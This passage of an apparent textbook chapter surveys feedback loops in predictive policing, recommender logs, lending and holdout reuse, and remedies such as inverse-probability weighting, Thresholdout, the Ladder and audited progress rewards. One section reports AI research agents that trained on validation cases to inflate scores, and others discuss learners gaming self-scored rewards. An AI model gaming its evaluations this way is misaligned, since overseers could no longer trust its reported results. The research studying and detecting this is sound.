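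If the two regions have the same crime rate, each region's share of patrols eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting numbers of balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. With 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past drug incidents in two regions of Oakland, California, the first region would keep about 62% of the patrols indefinitely, and the police would never learn that the crime rates were the same.

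If the crime rates differ at all, in the urn model every patrol eventually goes to the region with the higher rate. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, A has a crime rate of 10% and B has 11%, and B ends up with all the patrols although it should get about 52%. This happens because a region's new records depend on its crime rate multiplied by its share of the patrols, so a region that already has more patrols gains records faster than its crime rate justifies.

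"Eventually" can be a very long time. If we ignore luck and start with one ball each, B would need over 30 billion recorded crimes before it drew 90% of the patrols. Discarding old records makes this much faster, because each new record is then a larger share of the total. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used estimated drug use in two Oakland regions as the true crime rate, which would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the region with more drug use. Within 1,000 simulated days, the urn was sending nearly all patrols there.

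Crimes reported by the public weaken the loop, since residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both reflect the true rates, then by Ensign and colleagues' formula the busier Oakland region would settle at about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, region B would get 53.6% instead of 52.4%. The loop still distorts the allocation, but by a few percentage points rather than completely.

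#### The proposed correction

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn by discarding some of the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police ignore 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. With p as A's share of patrols and λ as the crime rate, the chances of adding a ball are

$$\text{A: } p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p)\qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p$$

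The factor p(1 − p) is the same in both, so new balls arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. Reweighting cases by how likely the learner was to see them uses the same idea.

In the simulations, the corrected urn settled close to the right split. Ensign and colleagues then simulated a year of patrols with the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software. The algorithm's allocations varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right split. With the correction, they were still noisy but varied around the right split.

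The correction removes the effect of where officers go, but it assumes that they discover the same fraction of crimes everywhere. If they record twice as large a fraction in A, the corrected urn will treat A as having twice the crime.

#### Oakland and Baltimore

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) had earlier run PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's real drug-crime records. Arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. Lum and Isaac then simulated a feedback loop by adding 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent patrols. Over a simulated year, the difference in predicted crime between the targeted areas and the rest grew.

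The study used real records but simulated the patrols, and the 20% was an assumption. As The Markup (2021) points out, the study did not use predictions that PredPol had made for any police force. PredPol also did not forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the study used drug crime because health surveys provide an independent comparison, and that reports from the public can be unrepresentative too. The simulated loop does not depend on accurate drug-use estimates.

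Older methods can create the same loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with hot spots policing, which sends officers to areas with many recent crimes. The study used real crime records from Baltimore and assumed that an officer has a 50% chance of detecting each crime in the same neighbourhood. Both methods concentrated patrols over 300 simulated days. PredPol's algorithm was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster. In some settings the loop led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, so which neighbourhoods are over-policed depends on the city and the records.

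### What happened when police used the software

A randomised trial in Los Angeles provides some evidence from real patrols. Each day, officers in three divisions received a map of 20 small target areas, drawn up by either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the choice between them made at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests in the target areas were roughly twice as high on algorithm days. Arrests per recorded crime on those days were about the same as on analyst days in two divisions and lower in the third.

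Two of these researchers helped develop the algorithm, and they argue that simulations based on drug arrests do not describe its normal use. The trial's forecasts used burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. In the urn model, reported crimes weaken the loop, which supports the researchers' argument. They accept that forecasts based on arrests, or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue, would be more concerning.

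But the trial was a poor test for a feedback loop. The two maps alternated daily in the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the records over months would have affected both. Dividing arrests by recorded crimes also hides part of the problem if patrols add crimes to the record.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closer to measuring the feedback loop. In November 2019, an unnamed American city with over a million people added two types of burglary to the crimes its PredPol software used, which changed where the software sent patrols. The software also kept computing target areas from the original set of crimes, but the police no longer received them. This let Jabri compare what happened in areas chosen by the same rule with and without instructions to patrol them.

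Instructions to patrol reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas per shift, or nearly 30%. Reports of gunshots rose by slightly more than 0.5 per 1,000, an increase about equal to their average level. There was weaker evidence of a rise in traffic incidents, most of which officers themselves find. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so these are the effects of the instructions and not of a known amount of patrolling.

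The software used gunshot reports as an input, and patrolling an area increased those reports, which made the software more likely to send patrols back. Part of the loop that Lum and Isaac simulated was therefore present in a working system. But serious crime, which was also an input, fell by more, so patrols probably lowered an area's predicted risk overall. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software uses. A city that included traffic offences might get a runaway loop, while one that used only serious property and violent crime might get a loop that partly corrects itself.

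Jabri's comparison estimates what would have happened without the instructions, but only over a single shift, so it doesn't show where patrols would have gone after several years without the software. None of this evidence suggests that PredPol's algorithm was reward hacking. In its published form, the algorithm fits past crimes and ranks areas by predicted risk, and it gets no reward when patrols confirm its forecasts.

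### Recommenders and their logs

A recommender records how people respond to the items it shows them, and developers use those logs to train and evaluate the next version. To see how unrepresentative the logs are, we need to know how people respond to items the recommender did not choose.

*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison using data from a short-video service that occasionally replaced one video in a list of recommendations with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. Across the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, people watched an average of 34% of a video when the recommender chose it and 13% when it was drawn at random.

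Comparing each video with itself across the two sets left about 73% of the average gap, so most of the difference did not come from the recommender showing better videos more often. This is what we would expect if the recommender is good at finding the right viewers for a video. Since that is its purpose, the 34% fairly describes how its recommendations performed, but it is misleading as a measure of the videos' appeal to users in general. The ranking of 38 video categories was more reliable than the averages, with seven of the top ten the same in both sets. The comparison is descriptive because the data did not include each video's position in the list, which could also affect how long people watch.

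Adjusting for each user's viewing habits reduced the error in the category averages by 80%, but the adjustment used the overall average from the random videos. When the researchers ignored the overall average and looked only at differences between categories, the error fell by 21%. Most of the improvement therefore could not have come from the ordinary logs alone.

#### Choosing between recommenders

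Developers often compare new recommenders by testing how well they predict held-out entries from old logs, but the old recommender influenced which entries those logs contain. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) checked whether the recommender rankings from such tests agree with rankings based on much more complete feedback. It tested 45 recommendation models, with different training settings, on films and short videos. For the videos, the more complete feedback covered 99.6% of all pairings of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos.

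They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite. For films, the highest value was 0.43, so the two rankings agreed on about 72% of pairs of models. For videos, τ was negative in every test setup, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59. A developer who used the video logs to choose between two models would therefore usually have picked the worse one.

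We can't attribute all of this to past recommendations, because Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They suggest other possible causes, including treating viewing time as a rating and the lack of time order in the video data. But the result does show that an evaluation on held-out log entries can be badly wrong even when no model has trained on them.

#### When two recommenders share a log

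Live experiments avoid some of these problems but have their own feedback problem. In a typical A/B test, some users get a new algorithm and the rest get the old one, but both algorithms keep learning from everyone's data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a test on a large commercial recommender in which each country received either the old algorithm or a new one that promoted recently published content. Among countries that kept the old algorithm, engagement with the promoted content was higher where users' past viewing overlapped more with that of users in countries that got the new one.

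This suggests that the new algorithm's choices produced data that changed what the old one recommended. But the overlap between countries was not random, so shared tastes may explain some of the pattern. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that a small test may also not predict the effect of a full launch, because an algorithm that serves a small share of users cannot create the data it would create by serving all of them.

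These studies are good evidence that recommendations shape later data in deployed systems, but they don't show whether any recommender was gaming its score. Unlike PredPol's algorithm, many recommenders train on engagement, so they may have an incentive to do so. But a recommender that matches people to videos they enjoy would also produce the gap between 34% and 13%. Distinguishing gaming from good matching requires training runs with different rewards, so logs from a single system are not enough.

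### Changing the cases instead of choosing them

A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. If it instead lends at a high interest rate, it may change whether the applicant repays, because expensive loans are harder to repay. *Performative prediction* is the study of this second effect, in which deploying a model changes the population it makes predictions about. Krueger and colleagues call the same effect auto-induced distributional shift and study it as something a learner might have an incentive to cause.

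The two effects need separate treatment because a prediction can change the population even if the learner sees every outcome. Suppose a lender approves everyone but charges more when it expects more defaults, so that

$$\text{actual default rate}=0.10+0.5\times\text{predicted default rate}$$

If the lender first predicts that no borrowers will default, 10% do. It updates its prediction to 10%, and 15% default. The next rates are 17.5% and 18.75%, and the process settles at 20%. At that point the prediction is exactly right, and a random sample of borrowers would confirm it. But the default rate is twice what it would have been if the lender had predicted zero.

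Valdrighi and colleagues, restating earlier work by Perdomo and colleagues, call such a resting point *performatively stable*, meaning that the model is the best one for the population it creates. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error after the population has responded to it. The two can differ. In the example, the stable prediction of 20% has an average squared error of 0.16. Predicting 0% is wrong, since 10% of borrowers then default, but its average squared error is only 0.10 because it makes defaults rarer and outcomes easier to predict.

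Perdomo and colleagues' main result is a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a stable model. Let ε be the most the population can move when the model changes by one unit. With β and γ defined much as in the earlier convergence theorem, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if that factor is below 1. If β/γ is 4, for instance, the condition is that ε is below 0.25.

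The result assumes that the learner sees outcomes for the whole population. Valdrighi and colleagues' example with x = 1 and x = −1 shows that it can fail under selective labels, even when ε is 0. They propose keeping the refused applicants in the training data and assuming the worst about them, within limits on how likely each is to repay. They prove that one round of retraining then ends within a fixed distance of where it would have ended with full information, and that this distance shrinks as the limits get tighter or the lender approves more people. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome. It still depends on the limits being correct, and the lender cannot use its own records to confirm them for people it has never approved.

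Both effects can be present in the same data. Jabri found fewer serious crimes in the areas that police were told to patrol, probably because the patrols prevented some of them, which changes how much crime happens. The extra traffic incidents probably came from officers noticing offences that would have happened anyway, which changes only what the police see. A crime record looks the same in either case, so a system that learns from the totals cannot distinguish an area that has become safer from one where the police have stopped looking.

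## Remedies that take the measurement out of the learner's hands

A police force could tell a safer area from a neglected one by sending a few patrols to randomly chosen places. These patrols would find less crime in an area that had become safer, but not in one that the software had just stopped recommending. The software could still direct most patrols, but some of the evidence about its accuracy would come from patrols it didn't direct.

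A data gate similarly separates choosing from measuring for tasks the learner writes itself, and 64 untouched questions did the same for Hu and Tang's loops. Researchers have also developed methods for harder cases, where the learner chose all the labelled examples or the only holdout has already guided many decisions.

### Weighting cases by their chance of selection

We can correct for selection if we know each case's probability of being selected. The standard method is *inverse-probability weighting*, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson set out in 1952 for sample surveys. It weights each selected case by one divided by its probability of selection, so a case with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten cases.

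Suppose a pool has three points, and a model's squared errors on them are 1, 2 and 9, which average 4. The learner tests the model on one point and favours the easy ones:

| Squared error | Chance of selection | Weighted estimate of the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1/(3 × 0.6) = 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2/(3 × 0.3) = 2.22 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 9/(3 × 0.1) = 30 |

Without weights, the learner reports an error of 2.1 on average, about half the true value. With weights, the average report is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 2.22 + 0.1 × 30, which is exactly 4, but each single report is far from 4. If the learner had picked points in proportion to their errors, with chances of 1/12, 2/12 and 9/12, every weighted estimate would have been exactly 4. Weighting therefore works best when the learner favors points with large errors and worst when it avoids them.

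Weighting fails if some points have no chance of selection. If the learner never picks the third point, the weighted estimate averages (1 + 2)/3, or 1, and no weights on the other two points can recover the third point's error of 9. The learner that kept the half of its pool nearest to a line gave the other half no chance of selection, so weights could not have corrected its score.

#### Correcting an active learner

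Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, adapted this idea to a learner that picks points one at a time and never picks the same point twice. The pool shrinks with each pick, which makes the simple weights wrong. Suppose the learner picks M points from a pool of N. At its mth pick, N − m + 1 points remain, so random selection would give each of them a chance of 1/(N − m + 1). If $\rho_m$ is that chance divided by the actual chance of the pick, the corrected weight is

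$$v_m=\frac{(M-m)+(N-M)\,\rho_m}{N-m}$$

If the learner was more likely to pick a point than random selection would have been, that point's weight $\rho_m$ is below 1, so it counts for less. If the learner picks at random, or labels the whole pool, every weight is 1. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss, as long as the pool is a random sample from the population and every remaining point has some chance of being picked at each step.

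The proof also assumes that the model does not depend on the selected points. This matters because two biases affect a training score. *Statistical bias* comes from an unrepresentative sample and would distort even the score of a model that had never seen the sample. *Overfitting bias* comes from scoring a model on the cases it was fitted to. The weights remove only the statistical bias, so a weighted training score can still be too optimistic.

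In their experiments, the weights helped linear regression. The active learner had picked too many unusual points, which tilted the unweighted line, while the weighted line was close to the best line for the whole pool after a few labels. In a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, the weights removed the bias from the estimated loss, but the network trained with them did slightly worse on test images. Changing the images, the class balance or the type of network gave similar or slightly worse results.

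Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two biases with opposite signs. An active learner picks hard cases, which makes its training loss too high, while overfitting makes the loss too low. In a flexible network the two biases can be about the same size and partly cancel, so removing one makes the total bias larger. A straight line overfits very little, so nearly all of its bias comes from the selection.

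Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, using networks that adapt their depth to the amount of data and so overfit less. If the explanation were right, the weights should have helped these networks. On the three regression data sets the paper discusses in detail, the weights removed the statistical bias but left the test error essentially unchanged.

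Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights reduce bias but add variance, as in the three-point example. Test error is the sum of squared bias and variance, so variance cannot cancel a bias. On this account, the weights helped linear regression because they added little variance, since a few points are enough to determine a line. Their experiment is not decisive, partly because they are inconsistent about which bias is larger in their networks. The result counts against Farquhar and colleagues' explanation only if the statistical bias is larger. Both groups agree that an unbiased training score does not guarantee a better neural network.

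The weights have been more useful for testing finished models, which cannot overfit to the selected cases. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a second model that takes little compute to guess which test cases a language model would find hard, and labelled those cases more often. With the same number of labels, the error in the estimated loss was typically 32% lower than under random selection. The method did badly in one setting, which they attribute to many wrong labels in the data set. A user who runs such a test once cannot see how much noise the weights added, so Berrada and colleagues also estimate the likely error from the single run. Their 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) continues work on the estimator, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via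 Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compares a newer method with versions of it.

### Leaving some choices to chance

Many selection rules always take the highest-scoring case, so the others have no chance of being picked. Farquhar and colleagues describe a simple fix in which the learner picks a case at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the highest-scoring one. Every case then has some chance of being picked, so the weights can correct for selection bias.

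Suppose the lender that refused 500 of its 1,000 applicants now lends to a random 50 of those it refused. On average, 30 repay and 20 default, and the defaults cost the lender money. Each of the 50 loans represents ten refused applicants, so the lender can estimate that 300 of the 500 would have repaid and that its accuracy over all applicants is 67.5%, not the 95% it measured on those it approved.

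The random loans add 20 defaults to the 25 among the lender's ordinary loans, but they also bring in 30 good customers. The estimate has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. With only five random loans, the lender would expect two extra defaults, but the standard error would rise to about 11 points. Halving the standard error takes roughly four times as many random loans.

Exploration may not be enough unless the learner also weights the data it collects. In Valdrighi and colleagues' extreme example, every applicant would repay, but a lender that starts by approving only the 10% with x = 1 learns to refuse the other 90%, who have x = −1, permanently. Suppose it lends to a random tenth of those it would refuse. Its records then contain ten borrowers with x = 1 for every nine with x = −1. Retraining on these records without weights still produces an estimated repayment chance of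 about 47% for people with x = −1, just below the cut-off, so the lender goes on refusing them. If it counts each random loan ten times, retraining moves θ back to 0, and the lender approves everyone.

Neither random patrols nor the corrected urn can fix the bias that arises when officers record a larger share of the crimes in one area than in another. Making a loan at random doesn't show what would have happened at a different interest rate.

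### Why a holdout wears out

A model's score on a random holdout is unbiased if the model was built and chosen without using that holdout. Once the learner uses the score to decide what to try next, its next model depends partly on which cases happened to be in the holdout, so repeated use turns the holdout into a second training set.

Designing submissions around precise holdout scores can produce much larger errors than picking the best of a fixed list. With k fixed candidates and n holdout cases, the largest error grows roughly as √(ln k / n). *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that it can grow as √(k/n) when a participant uses precise scores to design submissions. With 4,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, the formulas give 0.04 and 0.5, ignoring constant factors.

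An ordinary analysis can also overfit a holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. Each case had 10,000 attributes and a label, all pure noise. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50%. Comparing the two results could not reveal the overfitting, because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes.

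#### Releasing less information

Dwork and colleagues propose a *reusable holdout* that the analyst can access only through a program called Thresholdout. When the analyst asks how accurate a model is, the program compares the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout. If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program returns no more results, much as Rodemann and Bailie's stopping rule halts a learner before its sample can drift too far.

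The noise limits how much any single holdout case can influence the answers, so the analyst cannot fit the peculiarities of those cases. In the pure-noise simulation, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. When 20 of the attributes predicted the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The simulation did not meet the proof's very demanding conditions. The paper's formula requires about 1.7 million holdout cases to answer 1,000 questions to within 0.1, with 95% confidence and a budget of one.

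Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler remedy for machine learning competitions, in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores. It shows a team a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. Since scores run from 0 to 1, only a limited number of these improvements are possible, and the team learns very little about the hidden labels from most submissions. The drawback is that a team never learns the exact score of a submission that doesn't improve enough.

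With a suitable margin, the error of the best reported score shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as many cases. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the rate to $n^{-0.4}$ by adding randomness, which reduces the factor to 5.7. No method could reduce it below about four.

Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The rankings changed only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant. The test shows that the Ladder did no harm, but it doesn't show that the Ladder was needed, because little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

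#### Holdouts and AI research agents

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) also found that ordinary reuse of a validation set did little damage. AI agents developed models on eight data sets, and performance on a separate holdout kept pace with validation performance. In another set of runs, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. The resulting models were at least as good as those developed with full scores on all eight data sets, so a designer may lose little by withholding the scores.

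The results changed when the agents could read the validation cases and had instructions to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agent had trained on the validation cases. Bertran and colleagues could detect this by giving a fresh agent only the training data and a very short description of the method, which could convey a good general method but not the details of thousands of validation cases. The fresh agent failed to reproduce the result at each of these 38 checkpoints and at only 6 of the other 64.

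Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, set a stricter requirement that every change a loop adopts should be a real improvement. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, and they scored every change on the same evaluation set. Under their rule, REUSE, the model is told only which change the loop adopted, if any.

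Those decisions still reveal something about the evaluation set. REUSE therefore counts every history of decisions that could have led to the current round and divides a fixed error allowance among the comparisons they could produce. As the number of histories grows, so does the evidence required for an adoption. Suppose there are 2,000 cases, the old and new versions differ on 10% of them, and the total error allowance is 5%. By REUSE's formula, the smallest improvement the rule can reliably detect is about 2.7 percentage points in the first round and 6.0 points in round 100 after three adoptions.

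Over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation cases, three of the rules they compared gave these results:

| Rule | Real improvement (points) | Adoptions per run | Adoptions that did not help | Optimism (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the best measured gain | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 of about 390 | 0.43 |
| Divide the error allowance evenly over all comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

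The greedy rule adopted many useless changes but ended with an equally good program, and its optimism was small. This fits Hu and Tang's finding that stricter rules did not beat greedy acceptance. Sun and colleagues instead gained a record in which each adopted change could be trusted. With 10,000 evaluation cases, the even division also had no false adoptions and improved the program by 6.90 points, against 7.19 for REUSE. So careful accounting of histories matters most when evaluation data are scarce.

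### Paying for progress on a fixed audit

The methods above protect a score that people use to judge a learner. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) instead consider a learner that trains on a reward for making progress. The learner chooses its own training data, but they measure its progress on a fixed audit distribution that it cannot choose or alter.

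Let E(θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on the audit. The reward at step t is the fall in that loss:

$$r_t=E(\theta_{t-1})-E(\theta_t)$$

If the loss rises, the reward is negative. Suppose the audit loss goes from 2.0 to 1.5, up to 1.8 and then down to 1.2. The rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6. They add up to 0.8, which is exactly the improvement from 2.0 to 1.2. This always happens, because each intermediate loss enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

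$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=E(\theta_0)-E(\theta_T)$$

The learner's total reward therefore cannot exceed its total improvement on the audit, however long it trains. A source of pure noise also cannot keep producing reward, because the loss on it has a lower bound.

In practice, the audit is a finite sample. Let Δ be the largest gap between sample loss and true audit loss for any model the learner could reach. The sample may overstate the starting loss and understate the final loss by up to Δ each, so the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ. This bound does not depend on the number of steps, because the intermediate losses still cancel.

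The difficulty is in keeping Δ small. If the learner can reach N models and the loss varies over a range R, then with 95% confidence

$$\Delta\le R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40N)}{2n}}$$

The excess 2Δ is at most 0.21 with a thousand models, 10,000 audit cases and a range of 4.6, as in Mittal and Gupta's experiments. Training a large neural network can lead to so many possible models that the limit may be too high to rule anything out.

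#### Where the proof fails

The cancellation occurs only if progress is measured with the same fixed loss every round. Suppose a learner alternates between two skills, and in each round its loss falls from 2 to 1 on the skill it practises and rises from 1 to 2 on the one it neglects. If it measures progress only on the skill it is practising, it earns a reward of 1 every round forever. An audit that weights both skills equally would show no progress.

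It also needs the negative rewards. If a designer ignores them, the learner in the numerical example earns 1.1 instead of 0.8, and a learner that keeps forgetting and relearning the same material can earn unlimited reward.

Mittal and Gupta confirmed both failures in experiments with generated grid puzzles. Progress was 29 to 30 when scored on the learner's own data but 0.72 to 0.74 on the audit, so self-scoring overstated progress by a factor of about 40. When they strengthened the bias in the learner's choice of data, audited progress became slightly negative. In a separate test that ignored negative rewards, the learner collected a reward of 1.42 while its audit performance got slightly worse.

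A reused audit can fail like any other holdout. When the learner trained directly on a small audit sample, it seemed to improve by 2.39, but its loss on fresh cases rose by 1.50. An adaptive procedure that saw only exact audit scores also exceeded the calculated limit when the sample was small. The procedure stayed within the limit when the audit released less information, whether through the Ladder, rounded scores or several other methods. Sun and colleagues object that work of this kind restricts feedback without accounting for what the remaining decisions reveal. Mittal and Gupta's proof leaves this problem to whoever has to show that Δ is small.

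#### How much it helped

They also tested whether the audited reward leads to better choices of training data. A scheduler could train a model on 24 kinds of learnable puzzle or on 8 kinds of random noise. Over 20 runs of 5,000 steps, the results were:

| What guided the choice | Accuracy | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |
| Random choice | 0.376 | 25.0% |
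| Progress on the audit | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Advance knowledge of which kinds were noise | 0.391 | 0% |

When the learner was rewarded for prediction error, half of its training went to noise, as expected from the noisy-TV problem. Rewarding audited progress avoided this and came close to the result obtained with advance knowledge. But it beat random choice by only 0.011, a lead that Mittal and Gupta call narrow, and random choice needs no audit. The experiment supports the audit mainly as protection against a bad reward, not as a way to learn much faster.

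### Who chooses the audit

Each of these guarantees applies only to a particular set of cases. Farquhar and colleagues' weights restore the balance of the pool, a holdout represents the source of its cases, and the audited reward equals improvement on the audit cases. If the set leaves out something important, the guarantee can hold while the model gets worse.

Suppose a model will do two kinds of work equally often, but 90% of the audit covers the first kind. A training step lowers the loss on the first kind by 0.2 and raises it on the second by 1.0. The audit loss falls by 0.08, so the learner gets a positive reward, although its average loss in use rises by 0.4. The reward accurately measures the change in audit loss, but the audit's mix of work differs from the mix in use. Continued training will favour any similar step the learner finds, so this is worse than an occasional blind spot.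 Mittal and Gupta concede that their guarantee doesn't show that the audit covers everything a deployer cares about.

Drawing the audit at random from the population would fix the proportions, but someone would still have to decide how much extra weight rare, dangerous cases deserve. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 1,000 cases, an audit of 10,000 will contain about ten examples, and failing all of them lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. To run a random audit, a lender would also have to lend to people it would normally refuse. For a general-purpose language model, there may be no list of future uses to draw from.

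An audit can also go out of date. Replacing it with a fresh sample from the same distribution is fairly safe, since each sample adds at most its own 2Δ to the excess. Changing the distribution is riskier, because the rewards no longer add up to progress on any single measure. The learner could be rewarded for gaining skills under the old audit and later lose them without penalty under the new one. But an audit whose distribution never changes will not cover new kinds of work.

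| Remedy | Inflation it removes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weights | Error from choosing some cases more often than others | Known selection probabilities, none of them zero, and a model not fitted to the same cases |
| Random exploration with weights | Error from cases the learner would never have chosen | Accurate records, and someone willing to bear the cost of random choices |
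| Reusable holdout (Thresholdout) | Overfitting to a holdout that guides later choices | A large random holdout and few enough cases of overfitting to stay within the budget |
| Ladder | Overfitting of the best reported score | Users need only the best score, and real improvements exceed the margin |
| Adopt-or-reject feedback (REUSE) | Adopted changes that only seem to help | The evaluation set is a random sample and affects the search only through these decisions |
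| Signed progress on a fixed audit | Reward for progress on self-chosen data, or for forgetting and relearning | The audit covers what matters, and the learner cannot alter or memorise it |
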